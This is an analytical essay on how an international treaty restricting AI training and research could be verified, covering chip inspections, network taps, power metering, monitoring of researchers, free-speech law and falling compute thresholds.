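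Shavit also estimated how many inspectors the scheme would need. He assumed 10 million AI chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of 10^25 FLOP per run. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 randomly chosen chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run that had reached at least twice the limit within 30 days of its end. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

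His hypothetical stock of chips is equivalent to 30 million H100s, somewhat more than the roughly 20 million Epoch AI counts, so the estimate is still a reasonable guide. The estimate depends heavily on the limit. On the same assumptions, the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take ten times as many inspections and about 2,300 inspectors, which a group of rich governments could afford. But catching unlicensed runs of 10^22 FLOP, where the draft's permit rule begins, would take more than 20 inspections a year for every chip in the world.

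### Testing whether the log is complete

An owner could keep an accurate log of permitted work but leave one run out of it. Baker and colleagues therefore separate the claims that inspectors have to check: the declared work is what the owner says it is, it obeys the rules, and the known data centres are doing nothing else. Searches and chip tracking address a fourth claim, that there are no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest, so a strong check on declared work is of little use without a strong check for undeclared work.

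One option is to put taps on the network, which are devices that record a sample of the data passing between machines. Inspectors can compare the recordings with the work the owner has declared. Large training runs need heavy traffic between chips, so an undeclared run ought to show up. The recordings would include code and user data, so both sides would have to vet the taps' design, take apart a random sample of the devices and analyse the recordings on a trusted cluster. The inspector would learn only whether the traffic matched the declared work.

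Taps between servers look feasible, but they miss traffic inside each server. Engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced parts of the machine to tap every chip. A single tap that recorded everything would also fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds or less, and nobody has worked out how to confirm from a sample of traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out whether the recordings fitted the declared work and the rules.

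Electricity meters are simpler and reveal much less. An inspector who measures the power supplied to a rack of servers can see when the machines are busy and how hard they are working, but not what they are computing. The meters are ordinary equipment, but it is hard to calculate the number of operations from the power used, because chips achieve anything from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their rated speed, depending on the task and the software. The weather may also matter. When Meta trained Llama 3, the speed of the run varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

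Inspectors could assume that the owner ran the declared work efficiently and ask for an explanation if it took too many chip-hours. They could also estimate the number of operations from the power used, or compare changes in power use with the pattern the declared work should produce. Baker and colleagues accept that any of these methods would leave a margin of error, and that a small share of a site's compute might go unexplained.

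That margin matters a great deal if the limit is low. One per cent of a site with 100,000 H100s is 1,000 chips, enough to reach MIRI's limit within weeks. Baker and colleagues aim to detect larger violations, in which thousands of chips are used for several months. Two thousand H100s running at rated speed for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP. Shavit used the same figure for his inspectors, and Al Ramiah and colleagues give it as a typical threshold. The methods for checking declared data centres therefore suit a limit of about 10^25 FLOP much better than MIRI's, which is the strictest proposed.

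Training is also getting harder to distinguish from ordinary use as algorithms improve and developers learn to spread training over distant sites. MIRI's *Summary* of earlier work by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart acknowledges this difficulty.

Baker and colleagues propose using six layers of verification at once, each of which could in principle be enough on its own: security features in the chips, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The last three depend on people, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise lists checks on declared chips alongside the monitoring of organisations that do high-risk research. The layers are largely independent of one another, but the three technical ones can probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress, so a treaty signed soon would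 rely mostly on the other three.

### How long it would take

The most optimistic forecast is in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford. It assessed several types of agreement and concluded that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Verification of detailed rules about AI in weapons would still be limited even after those five years.

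They would install specialised monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres and build a mutually verified data centre, similar to Shavit's trusted cluster but larger, where both sides would check the machines and software. An owner could then submit secret material to an agreed test there, and only the result would leave the building.

The forecast has some weight because Harack and colleagues assumed difficult conditions. They supposed that developers could train models across many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms might improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover this work too. But the forecast is still a judgement about equipment that nobody has built. The experts are also few and closely connected, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected experts would be. Miles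 Brundage is an author of both the Oxford report and the RAND paper. Aaron Scher, who led the MIRI draft treaty, is also an author of the Oxford report and gave feedback on the RAND paper.

The effort has been modest so far. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for monitoring hardware that attaches to AI chips, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for mechanisms of this kind. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that governments could try out monitoring methods in export controls, where they are already useful, before they need them for a treaty. A method that works on exporters who want to keep their licences might not work on a hostile state, but it would already have been used in practice.

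### What a rival could learn anyway

The main theoretical objection comes from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two scholars who set out to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activity to know that the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst where states can't see enough from outside, and where forbidden and permitted work go on in the same building. If no level of access is both enough to reassure one side and safe for the other, the two sides can't reach an agreement.

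Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, wrote *Proving the Negative* (2026) for the national security publication War on the Rocks. He imagines a deal in which the United States and China declare any training run above a threshold and monitor each other's runs. The same cluster might serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so a monitor checking the size of a run could also learn how quickly the other state can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

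Encryption would not entirely prevent this. Daley points out that even a series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and the pattern of outages could show how reliable a country's computers are. An adversary could combine these reports with satellite images and information about hiring and publications, and store them until better AI was available to analyse them.

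He thinks the problem makes itself worse. A government that fears spying will restrict the data it hands over, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand closer checks, and closer checks increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement less likely.

Supporters of privacy-preserving methods reply that a claim can sometimes be proved without exposing the data behind it. On a trusted cluster, the inspector gets an answer without access to the evidence. A zero-knowledge proof goes further by demonstrating mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But Shavit found in 2023 that cryptographic proofs of this general kind were far too slow for large training runs. Daley cites newer work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow tasks, which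 is encouraging but far from verifying a whole treaty when a state is hostile.

The reply works quite well against the worst fear, the theft of a model or its training methods. It works less well against inference from patterns, because someone has to report when and where each check took place. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable. He asks for what he calls filterability, which means the inspected side should be able to confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise that they ignored the rest.

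The choice of who runs the tests also involves a trade-off between secrecy and thoroughness. A fixed program that returns only yes or no leaks almost nothing, but its designers must foresee every problem. Human auditors can follow up anything odd, but they learn more about the owner's work each time they do. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually combine the advantages of both, since the operators could wipe the AI's memory afterwards, though it is unclear when such systems would be reliable enough.

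How much the remaining leakage matters depends on the kind of agreement. In Daley's example, a monitored race, the timing of a rival's experiments is valuable information. Under a halt there would be no frontier training schedule to reveal. But armies and intelligence agencies would presumably keep using the models they already had, on chips that inspectors would need to account for.

### Who gives up what

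Companies would bear most of the everyday burden. They would have to store transcripts of small training runs as well as large ones, because an inspector who found an unexplained fragment of weights could not tell which kind of run it came from. They would lose some computing time to logging, pay for extra equipment and either admit inspectors or send chips to a neutral site. Shavit thinks owners would accept an extra cost of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent. He also wants to exempt some chips for use in teaching and small-scale research.

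For governments, the checks would mainly threaten secrecy. Exempting military data centres from a treaty would leave a large stock of chips unchecked, but including them would require armies to let a rival's equipment inside. This dilemma may be a bigger obstacle than any technical problem.

Even a treaty that restricts only training would also affect ordinary users, because the same chips train models and answer people's questions. An owner who says a cluster spent the month answering questions has to support that claim. In Baker and colleagues' design, the owner's declarations include usage data, and inspectors check them by re-running a sample of users' prompts. The same would apply to customers who rent the chips for other work, such as physics simulations or the search for new drugs.

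Inspectors would not need to read the prompts, because a program on the trusted cluster could compare the answers and report whether they matched. But someone would have to keep the prompts until the comparison, including those that users expected the company to delete. Baker and colleagues recognise that storing them puts confidentiality at risk but think the risk is manageable.

Less intrusive methods would not examine users' data. Power meters, for example, don't record what anyone typed. Identity checks on chip buyers are already established, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates them as not invasive, but they show only who has the chips. In the long term, MIRI would prefer chips that can run models but cannot train them, so that nobody would need to examine what the chips were computing. Manufacturers already sell chips that specialise in running models, but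 a determined state might still be able to train models on them, so the new chips would need a design that specifically prevented training.

Checking large declared data centres does not require anyone to spy on the public. Shavit excludes personal computers and says that policing them would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". The checks intrude mainly on firms and states. For users, the intrusion could amount to a machine re-running a few of their prompts in a sealed room.

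Users would have less protection than the owners, though. The trusted cluster keeps a company's secrets safe because two suspicious governments each watch what the other does with it, but neither is there on behalf of the users. Baker and colleagues note that the testing equipment need not depend on the rule being tested, and Shavit's list of what inspectors could check already includes the content of training data. If both governments wanted to know what people were asking AI systems about, their precautions against each other would not stop them.

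## Monitoring researchers and their ideas

The MIRI draft would restrict research as well as chips, because better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares two models of similar quality. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million hours on H100 chips, while training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million on a weaker version of the same chip. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but its methods clearly helped. Restricting this kind of research would require monitoring researchers.

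Scher and colleagues worry about sudden advances as well as steady progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress in one step. Inspectors might get little warning of another jump like that. Researchers might also find an approach quite unlike today's large trained networks that needs far less compute, and a treaty built around chips would do little to restrict it.

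### Whether a cap on chips would stop the research too

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a strict enough cap might slow them down without anyone watching them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett of the pause debate) listed 36 improvements that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much compute each team had used. About half would still have been possible with no more than 8 H100s. The team that invented the transformer used one machine, whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation to develop, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, though some of these briefly needed a large cluster.

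These figures probably understate how much compute the work took. Papers report the experiments that succeeded, and the catalogue leaves out companies that keep their methods secret. But researchers who were short of chips would learn to use fewer. Barnett found that the compute behind a typical innovation was more than doubling each year, and if that continued, the typical one in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. A cap would then restrict research more than it would have in the past.

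Aaron Scher points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that many ideas work at a small scale and fail at a larger one, so a covert team would eventually need more chips to test its ideas and would become easier to find. It is not publicly known how heavily frontier research depends on compute. Scher also knows of no method that could reliably find every group of 8 H100 chips in the world.

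### What the treaty would forbid

The MIRI draft would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips or ways of making them. Scientists could still work on AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. An international office would decide which of the restricted research to ban and which only to monitor, and could revise those decisions as techniques changed.

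Governments would also have to stop people from helping with banned work, and the draft counts funding, teaching and publishing as help. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they take no pleasure in proposing it. They expect most researchers to obey the law, and suggest governments begin with publication and funding. But they think the penalties may need to be severe. In a footnote, they suggest states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

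### Three kinds of violator, 28 ways to catch them

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which Scher published in June 2026, leaves open exactly which research to ban and asks how governments could check that it had stopped. He has three kinds of violator in mind:

- a secret state project, with competent security and perhaps its own hidden data centres
- an established developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is good at AI, known to the inspectors and generally law-abiding
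- a rogue academic or small group, perhaps with ideological motives, who would probably make progress slowly unless they found a new approach to AI

Inspectors know where to find an established developer, so they mainly need access. With a secret project they first have to learn that it exists.

Scher chose 28 mechanisms from a longer list and sorted them into four groups by target. He put the most promising first within each group, after informally weighing drawbacks against benefits.

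| Target | Mechanisms, in Scher's order |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known high-risk targets; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews with researchers and officials; international search warrants; leaders' public insistence on compliance; lie detection; sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations (12) | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip-design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from several employees; advance registration of research plans; review before publication; education of researchers; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in AI models; secured workplaces |
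| Declared chips (5) | Review of training code for new methods; screening of what users ask AI models and what the models answer; review of training data; classification of chip activity; limiting chips to approved models |
| Spread of dangerous tools (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; keeping existing methods and data secret |

Five of these, including all three in the last group, would reassure a suspicious government without revealing what anyone was doing, so they aren't verification in the strict sense.

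Checks on chips and checks on research could support each other when inspectors review training code. A covert team might develop a new method on a few hidden chips, but it would want much larger clusters to get the full benefit, and most of those would be monitored. Inspectors could compare the code of each training run on the monitored clusters with a list of known methods. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence that somebody had been doing restricted research. This review wouldn't help if the team also had a large hidden cluster.

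Scher informally estimates that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, because most people and companies obey the law, investors would leave, and the work would probably carry a stigma. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the ban would be enforced. The figure is also an average across very different violators. Criminal law might end nearly all the work in companies and universities, but it would do little to stop a government's own project.

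### From whistleblowers to sting operations

Ranking the mechanisms by how far they intrude on people gives a different order from Scher's.

Whistleblowing is the least intrusive method because it relies on people who choose to come forward. Scher's model is the scheme run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft would also offer asylum to informants and their families, and would cancel any contract that forbade them to speak. Employers lose the most privacy, since their legitimate secrets may come out along with the violation. Scher and colleagues are more hesitant about paying informants, because governments may see it as paying their citizens to betray them. Asylum helps only those who can leave the country, which might be difficult for an engineer on a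 secret military project.

Signed statements are another mild measure. Five or more employees from different divisions would periodically declare that no restricted research was under way, much as American company heads have had to certify their accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Scher thinks this would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent cheater.

Resident auditors would work full-time inside the riskiest organisations. They would watch the organisation more than any one person. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors would see a company's confidential plans, and staff might speak less freely around them. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would supply the auditors, so Chinese officials could work inside American AI companies.

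Monitoring software on work devices would track individual researchers. Many employers and government agencies already use such software, but Scher acknowledges that having outside inspectors oversee it would be new. He suggests that programs could do most of the reading and pass on only what mattered. AI review of code would work the same way, provided that nobody could trick the AI. Under the strictest version, researchers would work without their own phones in secured rooms like those governments use for classified material. They would lose nearly all privacy at work, and much of what inspectors collected would concern permitted research. Scher nevertheless ranks the software third of the 12 measures in its group, well above several less intrusive ones, so an agreement that followed his priorities would adopt it early.

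Review before publication restricts free expression more than it invades privacy. Researchers would submit their results to the authorities, who could block publication. The US government already has this power over some inventions under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. It can forbid inventors to publish or even use their own work, and has issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography patents. Scher also proposes that researchers register their plans in advance, as they already do for drug trials and experiments on people. He hopes automation would make both checks quick. But nobody can reliably predict what a piece of research will lead to, so a cautious official would block some harmless work. Computer scientists in high-risk fields would also have to stop developing code in public.

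Interviews can include people who are not suspected of anything. Chemical weapons inspectors already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to do restricted work or now do something close to it, and the researcher's own government could sit in to prevent misconduct. Its presence would protect the researcher from foreign officials, but would also make it much harder to report a violation that the same government had ordered. The draft would also have inspectors track these researchers' employment. Its precedent is a gentler programme, a centre founded in 1994 that found peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists.

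Using spies and search warrants to monitor AI researchers would intrude on their private lives. Intelligence agencies would intercept communications, check financial records for suspicious hiring or chip rentals, and talk to people close to a researcher. Agencies have often used such methods to search for secret weapons programmes, and arms treaties since the 1970s have accepted that states watch each other with satellites and similar means. Looking for unknown projects is more troubling than monitoring known ones, because agencies must first work out who is likely to start one, and most of the people they look at will have done nothing wrong.

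A search warrant at least requires evidence about a particular person or place. Scher suggests that an international judge accepted by the host country should approve searches. The MIRI draft would instead allow up to 20 inspections of suspicious sites a year in any country, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. The Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. States can already request short-notice inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but none has ever done so.

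Lie detection is an attempt to find out what someone is thinking. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Scher thinks that even a weak signal could justify a closer look, and he wants research into better methods. But giving a weak test to many people would do a lot of damage. If it wrongly flagged one honest person in 20, screening 10,000 researchers would put about 500 innocent people under suspicion. A reliable test would be far more useful to inspectors, but it would also be far more dangerous if a government used it to ask about something else.

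Sting operations are arguably the most intrusive method, because the state deceives people to see whether they will break the law. Undercover officials would pose as recruiters for a secret project or as customers looking for chips. Police already use such operations against drug dealing, terrorism and the trade in weapons materials. Researchers could no longer trust an unusual job offer, and some of the people caught might never have broken the law without the invitation.

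Scher warns that some of the mechanisms "might be undesirable upon further inspection", but never says which. He singles out whistleblowing as posing little risk of misuse, and says that others would need extremely careful implementation to keep them from being used for repression or to suppress legitimate research. The order in which he lists the mechanisms is only a hint about which ones worry him, since it also reflects how well each one works. Lie detection and stings come last among measures against covert projects, and secured workplaces come last among those for declared organisations.

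### Thousands of people, or millions

Defenders reply that these measures would apply to thousands of people, not billions. Scher and colleagues calculate several totals, depending on who counts as relevant.

| Group | Rough size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | Common belief; in 2025 the head of Amazon's AGI lab put it below 150 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 2,708 contributors to six models, raised to allow for companies that publish no list |
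| Attendees at top AI conferences | 70,000 | Outside estimate |
| Staff of the main chip companies | 1 million | Published headcounts |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of online AI platforms and courses |

In his later paper, Scher takes tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of how many people would be monitored, far fewer than monitoring home computers would affect. For established developers, this is a good reply to concerns about the scale of surveillance. Inspectors could find nearly all the relevant staff through their employers, and the staff would know they were being monitored.

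It is weaker for the other two kinds of violator. A state could recruit from the million rather than the 5,000, and an academic with an unorthodox idea might not be on any list. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a different approach to AI. To reduce that risk, inspectors would have to extend the list to neighbouring fields, and it would grow quickly towards the figures at the bottom of the table. New graduates would join it every year.

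A ban on teaching or publishing certain ideas applies to everyone, even if officials watch only a few thousand people. One of the 28 mechanisms would monitor the general public directly. Scher proposes running automated classifiers over users' prompts and the models' answers on all monitored chips to find out whether anyone is using an AI model for restricted research. Many AI companies already scan for forbidden uses such as help with weapons, but this scan would cover everyone who used the models and report to an international body. Under Baker and colleagues' design for checking data centres, by contrast, nobody would judge what people had asked.

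### The objection from free speech

An American law against publishing research would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect judges to treat the classification of AI research as a prior restraint, a government order that blocks publication in advance. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not shown that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

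Nuclear weapons research is the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. Only one case has directly tested this doctrine. In 1979 The Progressive, an American magazine, planned an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from public sources. A federal judge blocked it, reasoning that publication could endanger life itself and with it the right to free speech. A newspaper then printed a letter containing the essentials, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on the doctrine, so it remains law with little precedent to support it.

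Supporters of a halt can cite the judge's reasoning because they think superintelligence could kill everyone. But the government had direct evidence of what hydrogen bombs do. Mark and Scher doubt a court would accept even a grave prediction about future AI in place of direct evidence, and they want any such law drafted with that test in mind. The case is also discouraging for would-be censors because the secret came out anyway.

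The rulings on encryption are closer to AI because they concern computer code. In the 1990s American export law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written as an academic project. He sued, and in 1996 a district court agreed that his code was speech. On appeal in 1999, the judges distinguished source code, which people write and read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The decision never became binding precedent. In Junger v. Daley (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but that judges should also consider what the code can do. Courts have since often upheld restrictions on software when the law targeted its function rather than its message.

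Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights, which mean nothing to a human reader, but probably does protect the training algorithms, which people discuss and teach. This is a problem for a treaty on research, because the government could control a finished model more easily than the algorithms that let somebody build the same model with fewer chips. They think a licensing system for models has better prospects, as long as it sets clear standards, decides promptly and allows appeals. Congress would need to pass new legislation for either system.

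Even a lawful ban might not keep ideas secret. Someone who learned how a hydrogen bomb works would still need materials that are very hard to get, whereas Barnett's figures suggest that useful AI research often needs only a few chips. Researchers could instead keep ideas secret voluntarily, which raises no constitutional problem. Before the Manhattan Project, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to hold back results that might have helped Nazi Germany, including one showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite's properties wrongly, so they turned to heavy water and never obtained enough. Szilard's approach worked among a small group with a common enemy, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether any of their ideas are dangerous enough to keep secret.

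### When AI systems do the research

All these arguments depend on humans doing the research. In June 2026 Scher judged that human researchers still mattered, but expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of the work, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement came into force.

If AI systems could replace human experts, covert research would be harder to detect. Human experts have employers, salaries and colleagues who may talk, whereas an AI system can be copied at almost no cost, and a small one may run on ordinary consumer hardware. Whistleblowing, interviews, lie detection and stings all depend on people, so they would be of little use against a project with hardly any staff. A covert team now needs both experts and compute. It would then need only compute, and the count of 5,000 researchers would no longer be a good guide to where the danger lay. Scher therefore regards secret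 data centres as the hardest problem.

Fewer people object to monitoring machines than to monitoring researchers. An AI model has no career to ruin and, as the law stands, probably no right to free speech. Inspectors could log everything it did on a declared chip without the legal and moral difficulties of logging everything a scientist does. This advantage shrinks when a person is using the model. The log would include everything the user typed, and Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that someone produces with an AI model as that person's speech.

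Another option is to build AI systems that refuse to help anyone break an international agreement, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They thought this was probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of work, but possibly extremely difficult for more capable ones. The refusals would also have to withstand deliberate attempts to remove them, which current methods do not guarantee.

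Scher would rather stop anyone from building AI that can do AI research. His example is a rule that limits computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and requires the finished model to score below a set level on tests of research skill. Governments could enforce this without monitoring any individual, at least for models trained on declared chips. The tests are the weak point, because evaluators can show that a model is able to do something but cannot yet establish the limit of what it can do.

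## How cheaper training widens what must be watched

As training methods improve, a government that forbids large training runs has to keep lowering its compute limit, and a lower limit covers smaller companies, universities and perhaps eventually private individuals. The faster the methods improve, the sooner inspectors would have to watch more than the largest sites.

Suppose that some capability takes C0 FLOP to train today, and that the compute needed for it falls by a constant factor g every year. After t years, training takes

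C(t) = C0 / g^t

If g is 3, the requirement falls to a third after one year and to a ninth after two. Rearranging the formula gives the time until the capability comes within reach of someone who can perform only B FLOP:

t = ln(C0 / B) / ln g

Peter Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that as training a dangerous model takes less compute, the legal limit on training in monitored data centres has to come down. Such a model can eventually be trained on clusters too small to require registration, so governments also have to extend registration to smaller clusters.

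### How fast the requirement falls

The best-known estimate of g, about 3, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how performance depended on a model's size, its data and its date. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The 95 per cent interval, from about 5 to 14 months, corresponds to a g between roughly 2 and 6. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first run that teaches a model most of what it knows, and leaves out gains from post-training.

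A later study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), estimates g at about 6, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. It combines 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. The range is so wide because the method depends on knowing how much capability a developer gains from extra compute alone, and the researchers could measure this for only 12 models, from three generations of Meta's Llama. The second generation implies a g of about 4, and the third about 20.

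MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures, but it measures something different, the speed at which developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. For each level of capability, the analysis took the least compute any developer had used to reach it and tracked how that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across levels was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was 60. Catching up is easier than leading because followers know the capability is achievable and can train small models on the output of stronger ones, a technique called distillation.

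MIRI's individual trends vary widely. The training compute needed to reach one level of capability fell 30,000-fold a year, while for another it fell only twofold. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the study with Google DeepMind, objected in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* that such scattered results showed the method was unreliable, and that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests. Yet when he and MIRI forecast the next year's fall for one level of capability, he guessed about 13-fold and MIRI 20-fold. Both agreed that threefold was too low for catching up.

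Anson Ho, who led both of the earlier studies, later reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is that the compute requirement falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50, though he says his number might change from day to day. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. So nearly everyone who has studied this thinks the requirement falls several times over each year, but they are working from a small pool of public data, and two of the main estimates share a lead author.

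### What sixteen chips could do

Under the MIRI draft, anyone could own up to sixteen H100s without registering. Running at full speed for a year, those chips deliver about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, 200 times as much, would occupy about 13,000 H100s for three months, which is roughly the size of site that satellites can find. The table gives the time until the same capability needs less than the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and the time until sixteen H100s could produce it in a year.

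| Estimate | g | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 16 H100s can do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Models on the combined scale | 6 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Ho's best guess | 10 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Catching up, median | 16 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Catching up, weighted average | 60 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The last two columns never differ by more than about eight months. Once the legal limit on training is too high, lowering it helps only briefly before the registration rule has to change too, which means finding all the owners who were previously too small to be covered.

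Some of the assumptions are easy to adjust. Chips don't run at full speed, and if they run at a third of it, the last column grows by a year at g = 3 and by about three months at g = 60. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability needs today. If it needs 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^26, the column grows by about two years at g = 3 and seven months at g = 60.

A more serious assumption is that g is the same at every scale. Many improvements help mainly in very large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments comparing the transformer with the older design it replaced. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6 times more efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the line to 10^23 gives a gain of over 20,000 times, but that extrapolates across several orders of magnitude, so I wouldn't rely on the exact number.

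If the pattern holds, though, progress at small scale is much slower than the headline rates. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain in total at around 10^16 FLOP, less than better hardware did. Ho and Besiroglu's team similarly warned in 2024 that they had no compelling evidence that anyone could train extremely small models to match much larger ones. The fall in required training compute from 10^26 FLOP could therefore slow well before a few chips are enough.

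Ho thinks, however, that much of the measured progress comes from cleaner, more carefully chosen and often artificial training data, and those gains need not depend on scale. In an early demonstration of distillation, a small model kept 97 per cent of a larger one's abilities for about 3 per cent of the training compute. But distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so the catch-up rates of 16 to 60 apply only after some project, legal or secret, has built a model with the capability in question. Until then, the lower estimates are the better guide.

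### What a halt would change

All these rates come from years in which companies spent freely on research and hardware, and the MIRI draft would reduce both kinds of spending. If research effort fell to 10 per cent of its former level, the upper end of Scher's guess, and progress slowed in proportion, the three years in the table at g = 6 would become thirty. Thirty is probably an overestimate, because the remaining researchers could pick the most promising ideas first and might have AI systems to help them. Still, even a partly effective ban would slow progress greatly.

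A cap on compute would do less without a research ban. Peter Barnett studied past innovations and concluded that only very tight caps would dramatically slow the search for better methods, and that governments would need to combine them with legal restrictions. In his 2026 paper, he expects that governments would need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

Timing matters too, because governments cannot make researchers forget a published method. He rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and the spread of hardware as difficult. A ban that began two years later would start from a lower C0 and have less room before the threshold had to fall.

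### Which controls weaken

As the threshold falls, the search for hidden sites fails first, while tracking new chips still works. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspections of registered data centres to keep working too, but to become more expensive as the number of sites grows. In the longer run, they worry about secret chip factories, which would become more feasible if a dangerous model needed only simpler chips. Such a factory would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

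Governments could also have to widen their monitoring suddenly. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Peter Barnett points out that if somebody trained a dangerous model despite the ban, governments would have to watch every cluster capable of running it. Ordering its deletion would not be enough, because the files of the largest public models take up only about a terabyte and nobody can prove that no copy remains.

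Capability can also rise without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several routes, including distillation, letting a model compute for longer on each question, and further training, which typically uses less than 1 per cent of the original run's compute. Existing thresholds mostly ignore these routes. The MIRI draft does set a separate, lower limit on further training, but a government worried about the other routes would have to examine how people use models as well as how developers make them.

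### The memory limit of 2026

The scope of the MIRI draft has already widened once. Its original rule on registering clusters counted only computing speed, because the drafters had assumed that ordinary internet connections were too slow to train a powerful model across many separate small clusters. A MIRI researcher then reviewed newer work on such training, simulated it at larger scales and decided that the assumption was unsafe.

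In April 2026 MIRI added a second test, under which a cluster also needs registration if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that this nearly doubles the cost of a covert run spread over unregistered clusters and requires five times as many sites, which gives informants and inspectors many more chances to discover the run.

The new rule changed nothing for owners of Nvidia's H100. The H200 has the same computing speed but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so a laboratory that could have kept 16 of them unregistered can now keep only nine. The rule therefore covers people who have done nothing different, because of what others might do with similar equipment.

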